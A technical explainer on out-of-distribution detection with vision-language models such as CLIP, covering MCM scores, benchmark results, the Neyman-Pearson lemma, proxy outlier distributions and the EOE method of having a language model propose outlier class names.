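# Choosing outlier labels for out-of-distribution detection without real outlier data

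## Detecting images of unknown classes by their labels

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list. The list might have ten classes: warplane, sports car, brambling, Siamese cat, antelope, Swiss mountain dog, bullfrog, garbage truck, horse and container ship. A photograph of a steam locomotive belongs to none of them, but the classifier still assigns it one of the ten labels, perhaps something like "garbage truck". Out-of-distribution detection recognises such pictures and sets them aside before anyone acts on the label. It matters most where a confident mistake can cause harm, as in driving or medical diagnosis.

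Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) assembled this list, called ImageNet-10, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. The locomotive comes from ImageNet-20, their companion set of twenty similar classes. Pictures of the ten listed classes are in-distribution (ID), and the locomotive is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. Both terms are relative to the list. A large pre-trained model may well have had locomotives in its training data, but the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines an image as OOD if it fits none of the class names the user supplies.

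### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score S(x) for each image and accepts the image as ID if the score reaches a threshold λ. The threshold is usually the value that 95% of ID images reach, so setting it requires no outliers. FPR95, the false positive rate at this threshold, is the share of outliers that also reach it. "Positive" means ID here, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector wrongly accepts. For example, if 190 of 200 ID images score at least 0.6, and so do 60 of 400 outliers, then λ is 0.6 and FPR95 is 60/400, or 15%.

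AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 50%. For example, suppose the ID scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the outlier scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Of the six pairs, the ID score is higher in four, lower in one and equal in one, so AUROC is 4.5/6, or 75%.

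### Classification with CLIP

Most of the work on outlier labels builds on CLIP, a vision-language model. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each step raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a true pair and lowers it for the wrong pairings in the batch. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.)

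To classify an image, the user writes each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a horse" and embeds the sentences. The cosine similarity s<sub>i</sub> between the image and sentence i, divided by a temperature τ, goes into a softmax, which turns the K similarities into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

A low temperature magnifies small differences between similarities. CLIP needs this because its similarities fall in a narrow range. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts them at around 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for others. For ordinary classification, CLIP multiplies the cosines by 100 (*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023), which is equivalent to τ = 0.01.

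The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. A new task requires only a new list of class names, and adding outlier labels to that list requires only a few more text embeddings.

### Maximum concept matching

The simplest detector of this kind uses the known class names and nothing else. Ming and colleagues called it maximum concept matching (MCM). Its score is the largest of the softmax probabilities:

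$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i} \; p_i(x)$$

They set τ to 1, so the scores all lie slightly above 1/K. The following similarities are invented but fall within CLIP's usual range. These values show how the score can fail on the ten-class list.

| Image | Similarity to "garbage truck" | Similarity to each other name | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck, clear view | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.1195 |
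| Steam locomotive | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.997 | 0.1074 |
| Garbage truck in fog | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.978 | 0.1055 |

The locomotive matches "garbage truck" poorly, but it matches every other label on the list even less well, and the probabilities have to add up to one. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.08 over the other labels is enough to give "garbage truck" a probability of 99.7%. Raising the temperature to 1 lowers all three scores towards 1/K, here 0.1, without changing their order, so any threshold low enough to accept the truck in fog also accepts the locomotive.

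The truck in fog fits the name "garbage truck" better than the locomotive does but scores lower. This can happen because adding the same amount to every similarity multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) state this as a proposition in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*. MCM discards the absolute strength of the best match, which they call its level, and keeps its lead over the average of the names, which they call its sharpness.

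MaxLogit, the plain maximum similarity, keeps the level of similarity that MCM discards, but it often detects outliers less well. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as ID, Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 69.08% for MaxLogit and 42.74% for MCM. They attribute the gap to an outlier's tendency to have nearly the same similarity to every name, which means that comparing the similarities helps to detect it. MaxLogit does better on CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species, where De la Jara and colleagues report an FPR95 of 2% for MaxLogit and 23% for MCM.

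Ming and colleagues also guarantee that, above a certain temperature T, MCM accepts no more outliers than the plain maximum does, provided that an outlier's second-best similarity always lies within some δ of the average over all names except the best. For 100 ImageNet classes against plant photographs, they estimated T from histograms at about 0.65, below their τ of 1. But this estimate is very sensitive to λ because its formula divides by Kλ − 1. With K = 100, lowering λ from about 0.011 to 0.0105 would raise T to about 1.25, above τ. The measured drop in FPR95 on that pair of datasets, 22.6 points, is better evidence for MCM than the bound.

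### From outlier images to outlier names

Before vision-language models, the direct approach was to train on outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) explains that the classifier trains on a large set of known outlier images and learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) states that, for a fair test, the outlier classes used in training must not appear among the test outliers.

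Fort and colleagues first reduced the number of images and then did without them. Their test case was CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, two collections of small pictures whose classes are semantically close. (The authors tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96% AUROC.) One example image per outlier class brought a fine-tuned image classifier to 98.7%. For CLIP they supplied only the names of the outlier classes. If the list holds K known names and L outlier names, the score is the share of probability that falls on the known ones:

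$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

In the invented example, suppose the image of the locomotive has a similarity of 0.30 to the added name "steam locomotive". At τ = 0.01, the total probability of the ten known names is then less than 0.001%.

With CIFAR-100 as ID, giving CLIP the ten CIFAR-10 class names raised AUROC from 69.49% to 94.68%. With CIFAR-10 as ID and the CIFAR-100 names added, AUROC rose from 89.17% to the same 94.68%. The two final figures have to agree because swapping the roles of the two lists of names turns the score S into 1 − S and leaves every pairwise comparison intact. For pictures of house numbers, adding the single word "number" to the CIFAR-100 names raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

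All of these gains depend on knowing which outliers will appear. Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022) tried to remove that assumption with ZOC, which trains a text decoder on top of CLIP's image encoder to generate candidate names for each incoming image, then adds them to the list. According to Ming and colleagues, the decoder's training set, the captioned photographs of COCO, covers the everyday classes of CIFAR but not those of ImageNet.

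The generated names can also duplicate the known ones. For a photograph of a bird in a tree, the decoder may generate "bird" and "tree". If "bird" is already a known label, the probability is split between the two copies, and the image scores about 0.5 instead of 1 even though it belongs to a known class. "Bird" is an overlapping label, meaning an outlier label that also fits images of a known class. Ming and colleagues built a stronger version of ZOC, with a better captioner and a filter for such duplicates, and found that MCM still beat it on all their outlier sets with ImageNet-20 as ID. Because they implemented the rival method themselves, the result shows that poor names can do harm but is weaker evidence of how good generated names could become.

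In deployment, the true names of the outlier classes are missing, so a detector that uses outlier labels has to obtain substitutes before or while the outliers arrive. NegLabel, a method by Jiang and colleagues, takes them from a dictionary. EOE, which Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) present in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gets them from a language model.

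### Far, near and fine-grained outliers

How much the names can add depends on how close the outliers are to the known classes. Far outliers come from a different domain, such as landscapes and interiors for a classifier of bird species. Near outliers resemble a known class but belong to a different category, such as a zebra when the list has "horse" or a wolf when it has "dog". With fine-grained outliers, the known and unknown classes are subdivisions of one category. For example, a classifier that covers half the species in a bird collection may receive an image of an ovenbird when its list includes the frigatebird but not the ovenbird.

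Cao and colleagues ran MCM on all of these. For comparison, they also ran a detector with the actual outlier names on its list. They call this detector "ground truth" and stress that it is unavailable in practice.

| Kind of outlier | Test | MCM, FPR95 / AUROC | True names added, FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Birds, cars, food or pets as ID; Places scenes as outliers | 2.71 / 99.40 | 0.12 / 99.97 |
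| Near | ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, both directions | 11.20 / 98.29 | 0.20 / 99.87 |
| Fine-grained | Half of each bird, car, food or pet dataset against the other half | 68.72 / 78.21 | 40.01 / 89.63 |

The right names remove almost all of the error for near outliers but leave 40% of fine-grained outliers undetected, so better names alone cannot solve the fine-grained case. The vision-language model itself is a likely cause. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that CLIP is poor at distinguishing aircraft variants, flower species or car models.

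The number of known classes matters as much as the kind of outlier, because an unfamiliar image is more likely to closely match one of them when there are more. On the same four far-outlier sets, MCM's average FPR95 was 0.33% with the ten classes of ImageNet-10 as ID, 32.58% with 100 ImageNet classes and 42.74% with all 1,000.

### The ImageNet-1K benchmark

The standard test therefore uses the long list, with ID images from ImageNet-1K. The outliers come from four collections that Huang and Li curated in 2021: photographs of 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, 50 categories each from the scene collections SUN and Places, and all of Textures, a set of surfaces and patterns. MCM with the mid-sized CLIP-B/16 model has an FPR95 of 30.91% on iNaturalist, 37.59% on SUN, 44.69% on Places and 57.77% on Textures. A larger CLIP model lowers the average from 42.74% to 38.17%, and averaging the embeddings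 of five differently worded sentences per class lowers it further, to 35.23%.

The benchmark is still in use; *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports its main results on it. However, some of the images it treats as outliers belong to ImageNet classes. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, cite an estimate that almost 60% of the Places set overlaps in meaning with ImageNet classes, and De la Jara and colleagues found a Places image that duplicates one in ImageNet. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts it as an error.

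Adaloglou and colleagues therefore chose six datasets with less overlap and recomputed the older scores on them with a much larger CLIP model. The table shows the results for the two detectors that need only the names of the known classes.

| Outlier set (ImageNet-1K as ID) | MaxLogit, FPR95 / AUROC | MCM, FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO (selected by hand) | 58.03 / 83.98 | 49.00 / 88.78 |
| IN-O (other ImageNet-21K classes) | 39.85 / 90.69 | 41.20 / 91.30 |
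| OpenImage-O | 35.54 / 92.52 | 16.80 / 96.64 |
| iNaturalist plants | 41.80 / 92.23 | 16.15 / 96.62 |
| IN-OOD (other ImageNet-21K classes, selected by hand) | 44.01 / 90.72 | 47.36 / 89.65 |
| Textures43 (subset of Textures) | 51.81 / 87.77 | 40.84 / 91.75 |
| Average | 45.17 / 89.65 | 35.22 / 92.46 |

Even with the large model, MCM accepts about a third of the outliers on average and nearly half of those in the two hand-selected sets. On IN-O, MCM has the better AUROC but the worse FPR95, which can happen because FPR95 depends on the few ID images with the lowest scores, while AUROC depends on all ID images.

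Results on ImageNet also transfer badly to other lists of classes. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets, and each had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. When the known classes were satellite images or line drawings, MCM performed close to chance, because even the ID images don't clearly match any one class name.

Their own remedy uses no outlier names. It converts the detector's score and the image's level and sharpness into percentiles among unlabelled ID images, then takes the lowest of the three, so an image is accepted as ID only if all three are high enough. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. A method that adds outlier labels should get below 30.5%, not just below plain MCM's 42.6%, before the improvement is attributed to the labels.

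## The best possible test when the outlier distribution is known

Experiments such as the comparison of MCM with MaxLogit rank the scores that someone has tried, but they don't show how well an untried score could do. When the distributions of ID images and outliers are both known, statistical theory gives an upper limit on how well any score can do.

Let p<sub>in</sub>(x) be the probability density of an image x among ID images and p<sub>out</sub>(x) its density among outliers. The null hypothesis is that the image comes from p<sub>in</sub>, and the alternative is that it comes from p<sub>out</sub>. A test flags some images as outliers and accepts the rest, so the set R of flagged images describes it completely. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that an ID image lies in R, and its power is the probability that an outlier does. Flagging every image gives 100% power but also a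 100% false-alarm rate, so comparing the power of two tests makes sense only at the same false-alarm rate.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the most powerful test in 1933. It depends on the image only through the likelihood ratio:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The likelihood-ratio test flags an image if r(x) exceeds a constant k, which the user picks so that the false-alarm rate equals a chosen level α. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with a false-alarm rate of α or less has greater power. Flagging an image x adds p<sub>in</sub>(x) to the false-alarm rate and p<sub>out</sub>(x) to the power, so the best test flags images in order of the ratio r(x) = p<sub>out</sub>(x)/p<sub>in</sub>(x), highest first, until the false-alarm rate reaches α.

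For the proof, let R* be the set that the likelihood-ratio test flags and R the set that some rival flags, with a false-alarm rate α<sub>R</sub> of at most α. Write 1<sub>R</sub>(x) for the function that equals 1 if x lies in R and 0 otherwise. Then for every image x:

$$\left[\,1_{R^*}(x) - 1_R(x)\,\right]\left[\,p_{\text{out}}(x) - k\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\right] \ge 0$$

Inside R*, the second bracket is positive and the first is 0 or 1. Outside R*, the second bracket is zero or negative and the first is 0 or −1. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral over all images:

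$$\text{power}(R^*) - \text{power}(R) \;\ge\; k\,(\alpha - \alpha_R) \;\ge\; 0$$

This completes the proof, except when so many images share the same ratio that no k gives a false-alarm rate of exactly α. In that case, the test flags a random fraction of the images whose ratio equals k, and the same argument applies.

### FPR95, AUROC and the Bayesian form

FPR95 uses the threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, so it equals one minus the test's power at that rate. The likelihood ratio has the highest possible power at that rate, and therefore the lowest possible FPR95.

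It also achieves the highest AUROC. To see why, set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen ID image. The share of ID images below that score is the false-alarm rate, and it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The power at that threshold is the probability that a random outlier scores lower than the chosen ID image, and its average over all ID images is AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{power}(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

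Since the likelihood ratio has the highest power at every α, its power also has the largest integral over α. Both metrics depend only on how the score orders the images, so any strictly decreasing function of r, such as 1/r or −log r, is an equally good ID score.

The Bayesian form adds the share π of incoming images that are outliers. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular image is one:

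$$P(\text{out} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi\, r(x)}}$$

For any fixed π, this probability rises with r, so changing π changes the probabilities but not the order of the images. For an image with a ratio of 10, the probability is 91% if half of all images are outliers and 9% if one in a hundred is. Even a 9% probability can justify an alarm. If missing an outlier is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, and one image in a hundred is an outlier, the detector minimizes expected loss by flagging every image with a ratio above 99/20, or 4.95.

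Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the optimal score is the same whether one limits one kind of error or weighs the two against each other, and only the threshold changes. They also stress that the ratio does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. The garbage truck in fog is ID, so an ideal outlier detector accepts it even if the classifier mislabels it. Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong is a different task with a different optimal score.

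### Two examples with normal distributions

Suppose each image is described by a single number x, which follows the standard normal distribution N(0, 1) for ID images. A natural alternative to the likelihood-ratio test is to flag images with low ID density. That density falls as x moves away from zero, so at a 5% false-alarm rate this test flags every x below −1.96 or above 1.96, regardless of the outlier distribution.

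In the first example, the outliers follow N(3, 1). The likelihood ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{3x - 4.5}$$

which rises with x, so the best test flags large values only. The cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.645. An outlier exceeds it with a probability of about 91%, whereas it lies beyond ±1.96 with a probability of about 85%. The density test spends half of its false alarms on values below −1.96, where outliers almost never occur.

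In the second example, the outliers follow N(0, 0.1²), a narrow peak in the middle of the ID distribution. Now

$$r(x) = 10\, e^{-49.5\,x^2}$$

which is largest at zero. The best test flags values within 0.063 of zero, an interval that contains 5% of ID images and about 47% of outliers. The density test catches practically none, because 1.96 is almost twenty standard deviations from the centre of the outlier distribution.

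| Outliers | Test | Flags | Power | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1) | Likelihood ratio | x above 1.645 | 91.2% | 8.8% | 98.3% |
| N(3, 1) | Low density | x beyond ±1.96 | 85.1% | 14.9% | 96.7% |
| N(0, 0.1²) | Likelihood ratio | x within ±0.063 | 46.9% | 53.1% | 93.7% |
| N(0, 0.1²) | Low density | x beyond ±1.96 | about 0% | about 100% | 6.3% |

In the second example, the density score ranks the images in the reverse order of the likelihood ratio, so its AUROC is 100% minus that of the likelihood ratio. Even the best test misses 53% of these outliers, because some ID images also lie near zero.

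Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, use the same pair of distributions to argue against density scores. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give the general version with N(0, ε²) and use it to explain a result that had puzzled many researchers. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained a density model on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher densities to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 test images. Their explanation was that the house numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, which matches the second example. A perfectly fitted density model could therefore give the same result.

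There is also a geometric reason why unfamiliar images need not have a low density. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent draws from N(0, 1), nearly all images would lie about 55 (the square root of 3,072) from the origin. The density would be highest at the origin, though almost no images would lie near it. As Zhang and Wischik point out, a region can lack samples without having a low density.

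### Density scores and uniform outliers

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wanted to use density to recognise inputs on which a trained network would be unreliable. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes the rule, which accepts an input if its density exceeds a threshold, for example one that retains 95% of the ID probability. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) present Bishop's justification in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The argument assumes that outliers are spread uniformly over a region of the input space. In that region p<sub>out</sub>(x) is a constant c, so the likelihood ratio is c/p<sub>in</sub>(x), and a high ratio means the same thing as a low ID density. Järve and colleagues add that density then also has the best possible AUROC, because it gives the same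 ranking as the ratio.

Uniform outliers are the simplest case in which the density score is optimal, but it is optimal whenever the likelihood ratio is a decreasing function of the ID density. If ID images follow N(0, 1) and outliers follow the wider N(0, 4), the ratio is ½e<sup>3x²/8</sup>, which grows with distance from zero, so flagging x beyond ±1.96 is again the best test. Density scoring thus assumes that outliers become more common relative to ID images as ID images become rarer.

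Whether that assumption holds depends on the coordinates. Suppose images differ only in their brightness b, between 0 and 1, and ID images have density 2b. A density score then flags dark images. If we measure the same images by b² instead, their ID density is 1 everywhere, so every image gets the same score. This change divides both the ID and outlier densities by 2b, so the likelihood ratio stays the same.

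Järve and colleagues suspect that one can always find coordinates in which the outliers are uniform. In one dimension, this is easy if p<sub>out</sub> is positive everywhere, because one can replace x with the share of outliers below it. But the conversion requires knowing the outlier distribution, and the ID density in the new coordinates is p<sub>in</sub>/p<sub>out</sub>, the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. The coordinates would therefore contain all the information that the density score was supposed to work without.

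Järve and colleagues estimated densities from the internal features of an image classifier instead of from pixels. AUROC was 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and 73.1% with the roles reversed. The best possible AUROC must be the same in both directions, because swapping the two distributions only inverts the ratio of their densities. The weaker result is therefore at least 13.8 points below the optimum.

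### Proxy alternatives

Zhang and Wischik treat the uniform distribution as one of many proxy alternatives, distributions that stand in for the unknown p<sub>out</sub>. They show that several detectors proposed as fixes for density scoring are likelihood-ratio tests against different proxies.

In fact, one can construct a proxy for any ID score S. Take a positive, decreasing function g and define

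$$p_{\text{proxy}}(x) \;\propto\; g(S(x))\; p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

provided that the right-hand side has a finite total. The ratio of this proxy to p<sub>in</sub> is high exactly where S is low, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma S is the best score against it. The proxy is not unique, however. For a density score, g(S) = 1/S gives a uniform proxy, while g(S) = 1/√S turns an ID distribution of N(0, 1) into a proxy of N(0, 2). A score alone thus narrows down the outliers for which it is ideal without fixing a single distribution.

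Some proxies remove features that ID images and outliers share. Ren and colleagues (2019) treated an image as a semantic part x<sub>S</sub>, such as an animal, and an independent background x<sub>B</sub>. They trained one density model on ID images and another on copies with random disturbances meant to destroy the semantic part and preserve the background. Dividing one density by the other then roughly cancels the background:

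$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{proxy}}(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x_S)\,p_{\text{in}}(x_B)}{p_{\text{proxy}}(x_S)\,p_{\text{proxy}}(x_B)} \approx \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x_S)}{p_{\text{proxy}}(x_S)}$$

The method doesn't have to separate the two parts of an image explicitly, but its performance is limited by how well the disturbances produce their intended effect.

Serrà and colleagues (2019) corrected for complexity, because density models tend to favour simple images. Their score is log₂ p<sub>in</sub>(x) + L(x), where L(x) is the image's compressed size in bits. This is a likelihood-ratio test against a proxy outlier distribution proportional to 2<sup>−L(x)</sup>, in which simple images are common. Suppose a plain house number has a log density of −7,000 and compresses to 6,000 bits, while a detailed photograph of a horse has a log density of −12,500 and compresses to 12,000 bits. Density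 alone favours the house number, but the corrected scores are −1,000 for the house number and −500 for the horse, so the horse looks more like an ID image.

Some detectors use only a classifier's output. One of them flags an image if the entropy H of the class probabilities is high, meaning that the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. For this detector, Zhang and Wischik derive a third proxy, proportional to e<sup>H</sup>p<sub>in</sub>(x). With ten classes, e<sup>H</sup> ranges from 1, when the classifier is certain, to 10, when it gives every class the same probability. The outliers in this proxy are therefore ID images, reweighted so that ambiguous ones are up to ten times as common relative to clear ones. This proxy is a poor model of outliers such as steam locomotives, although other choices of g would give other proxies for the same detector.

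Real data can also serve as a proxy. Lin and Gu did this for text, using requests to a dialogue system as ID data and unfamiliar kinds of requests as outliers. A common detector measures the distance from a request's features to the tenth-nearest training example. They argue that this distance estimates only the ID density, so using it alone amounts to assuming that outliers are uniformly distributed. Their score subtracts half the distance to the tenth-nearest Wikipedia passage, so a request that resembles general text gets a higher outlier score. Averaged over four datasets, FPR95 fell from 17.4% to 14.9%. The improvement was largest on Snips, a dataset of voice-assistant commands, where FPR95 fell from 13.4% to 9.6%. On a dataset of banking queries it fell only from 42.0% to 40.0%, so even a broad proxy leaves much of the error when the outliers are close to the known classes.

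Outlier labels specify a proxy by naming categories. Fort and colleagues scored each image by the share of softmax probability on the known names. This score has the Bayesian form if, for any given image, e<sup>s<sub>j</sub>/τ</sup> is proportional to the density of that image within category j, with the same factor for all names. With K known names and L outlier names, the score is then exactly the probability that the image is ID when all K + L categories are equally common, and the proxy is an equal mixture of the L named categories. CLIP's similarities need not meet the proportionality condition, so a list with the right names can still produce a suboptimal score.

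### Learning the ratio with a classifier

Estimating two densities over images is difficult, but the ratio requires neither of them separately. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analyse a binary classifier that learns to tell ID images from a set of training outliers. Let q(x) be the probability it assigns to "ID", and let p(i) and p(o) be the shares of ID images and outliers in training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image x contributes

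$$-\,p(i)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\log q(x) \;-\; p(o)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,\log\left(1-q(x)\right)$$

to the expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives the minimum:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(i)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p(i)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + p(o)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)} = p(i \mid x)$$

This is the Bayesian form again, written for the probability of being ID, so a perfectly trained classifier recovers the optimal ranking for its training outliers. That ranking does not depend on the ratio of ID images to outliers in training. The result holds only at the ideal minimum, which a real network may approach slowly or not at all.

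In the same formula, a uniform p<sub>out</sub> makes p(i|x) an increasing function of p<sub>in</sub>(x), so ranking images by density is equivalent to ranking them with a classifier trained to separate in-distribution images from random static. Such a classifier can succeed without learning any features that distinguish a garbage truck from a locomotive.

Many detectors learn the known classes and the outliers together. Let p(k|x, i) be the probability of class k for an image that is ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that several common methods combine this quantity with p(i|x) in one of three ways:

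$$s_1(x) = p(i \mid x)$$

$$s_2(x) = p(i \mid x)\,\max_k\, p(k \mid x, i)$$

$$s_3(x) = p(i \mid x)\left[\max_k\, p(k \mid x, i) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

The first two arise from a classifier with K known classes and one extra class for outliers. One minus the probability of the extra class is s<sub>1</sub>, and the largest probability among the known classes is s<sub>2</sub>. Outlier exposure, with its target of 1/K for every class on outliers, leads to s<sub>3</sub>. For an image that could be ID or an outlier, the best prediction is a weighted average of the class probabilities and that target:

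$$p(i \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, i) + \left(1 - p(i \mid x)\right)\frac{1}{K}$$

The largest of these K probabilities is s<sub>3</sub>.

If the known classes are never ambiguous, so that the largest class probability is always 1, all three scores rank images identically. Otherwise they can disagree, as in the following invented example with K = 10, where each score gives a different order.

| Image | p(i\|x), which is s<sub>1</sub> | Largest class probability | s<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>3</sub> |
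|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: resembles ID images, class unclear | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.290 |
| B: less typical, class certain | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.640 |
| C: resembles training outliers, class fairly certain | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.279 | 0.349 |

When the outliers in use follow the same distribution as the training outliers, s<sub>1</sub> is optimal, and any change to the order in which it ranks inputs can only make detection worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues construct an extreme case from one-euro coins. A classifier has to name the issuing country, but half of the photographs show the side that all countries share, where each country has probability 1/K. The training outliers are poker chips. s<sub>3</sub> doesn't separate the shared side of a coin from a poker chip, because it is 1/K for both: the bracket is zero for the coin, and p(i|x) is zero for the chip. s<sub>2</sub> does separate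 them, since it is about 1/K for the coin and zero for the chip.

The class probabilities can correct mistakes in p(i|x) on unfamiliar outliers. Suppose the training outliers were landscapes. A steam locomotive looks much more like the known vehicles than like a landscape, so p(i|x) might be 0.9. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "garbage truck" and "container ship", s<sub>2</sub> is only 0.45. The classifier learned these probabilities from ID labels, so they depend less on the choice of training outliers.

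Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with an extra outlier class on OpenImages, a large, varied collection of photographs. They then tested all three scores on other kinds of outliers.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 as ID, FPR95 for s<sub>1</sub> / s<sub>2</sub> / s<sub>3</sub> | CIFAR-100 as ID, FPR95 for s<sub>1</sub> / s<sub>2</sub> / s<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, unseen images from the training source | 0.05 / 1.65 / 1.74 | 0.07 / 1.26 / 1.27 |
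| SVHN house numbers | 2.36 / 7.51 / 7.69 | 11.58 / 37.06 / 37.27 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 72.00 / 55.16 / 55.19 | 93.94 / 84.50 / 84.51 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 56.41 / 44.57 / 44.67 | 81.29 / 78.17 / 78.19 |
| Average over all sets except OpenImages | 18.83 / 16.52 / 16.63 | 31.14 / 33.32 / 33.36 |

On OpenImages, s<sub>1</sub> is best, as the lemma predicts. On the other CIFAR dataset, whose classes are close to the known ones, s<sub>2</sub> lowers FPR95 by 17 points with one CIFAR dataset as ID and by 9 with the other. It hurts detection on house numbers, especially with CIFAR-100 as ID, where the classifier is less sure of its classes. Averaged over five combinations of ID data and training outliers, the three scores are nearly equal, at 19.3% to 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s<sub>2</sub>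 as the safest choice when the situation is unknown. The averages don't establish that it is more accurate, but it avoids both the failure with the coins and complete reliance on the training outliers.

### The premises of the lemma

The proof compares one ID density with one outlier density and uses the value of both at every image.

The first premise is that inliers follow a single null distribution, p<sub>in</sub>. If fog is more common where a camera is used than in the images used to set the threshold, p<sub>in</sub> has changed, and a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms may give many more.

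The second requirement is a single alternative distribution. It may contain many categories as long as their proportions are fixed. If 90% of outliers are locomotives and 10% are zebras, the likelihood ratio for the mixture is 0.9 times the ratio for locomotives plus 0.1 times the ratio for zebras. The test based on this ratio maximises the share of all outliers caught but may miss most of the zebras. With other proportions the best test is usually different, and if the proportions or the categories are left open, there is generally no single most powerful test.

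The third premise is that both densities are known. Paplhám and colleagues note that benchmarks instead provide samples from both distributions, which are enough to train a binary classifier. Without real outliers, only the ID samples or the known class names are available, so a proxy has to replace p<sub>out</sub>. The lemma then guarantees the highest power against the proxy, but the test's power against real outliers can be anywhere from very high to nearly zero.

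## Outlier labels proposed by a language model

EOE (Envisioning Outlier Exposure) has a language model guess which categories the outliers will come from. Cao and colleagues designed it for users who have only the names of the known classes, so it needs no outlier images and no training. It works as follows:

1. The user puts the K known names into a prompt that asks for categories outside the list.
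2. The language model returns new names.
3. A string comparison deletes any that are identical to a known name, which leaves L outlier labels.
4. CLIP's text encoder embeds all K + L names, each in a sentence such as "a photo of a horse".
5. For each incoming image, the detector measures the similarity to every name, combines the similarities into a score and compares the score with a threshold.

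The first four steps happen once per list of classes, so the detector never calls the language model while it is in use. Cao and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model from 2023, and set its sampling temperature to 0 to make its answers less random. They generated the names three times for each ID dataset and averaged the results.

### The three prompts

EOE has three prompts, one for each kind of outlier, so the user has to know which kind to expect. All three rely on what the language model has learned about how things look.

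| Prompt | Request | Number of names | Example of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Summarise the known classes into broad groups by appearance, then name classes that look like these groups but are unrelated to them | 500 in total | For 101 dishes: orchid, watermelon, sunflower, neon graffiti |
| Near | For one known class at a time, name look-alikes from other domains | 3 per known class | For "horse": zebra, giraffe, deer |
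| Fine-grained | Name other species or varieties of the same kind that are not on the list | 500 in total | For 50 foods: lychee chicken tacos |

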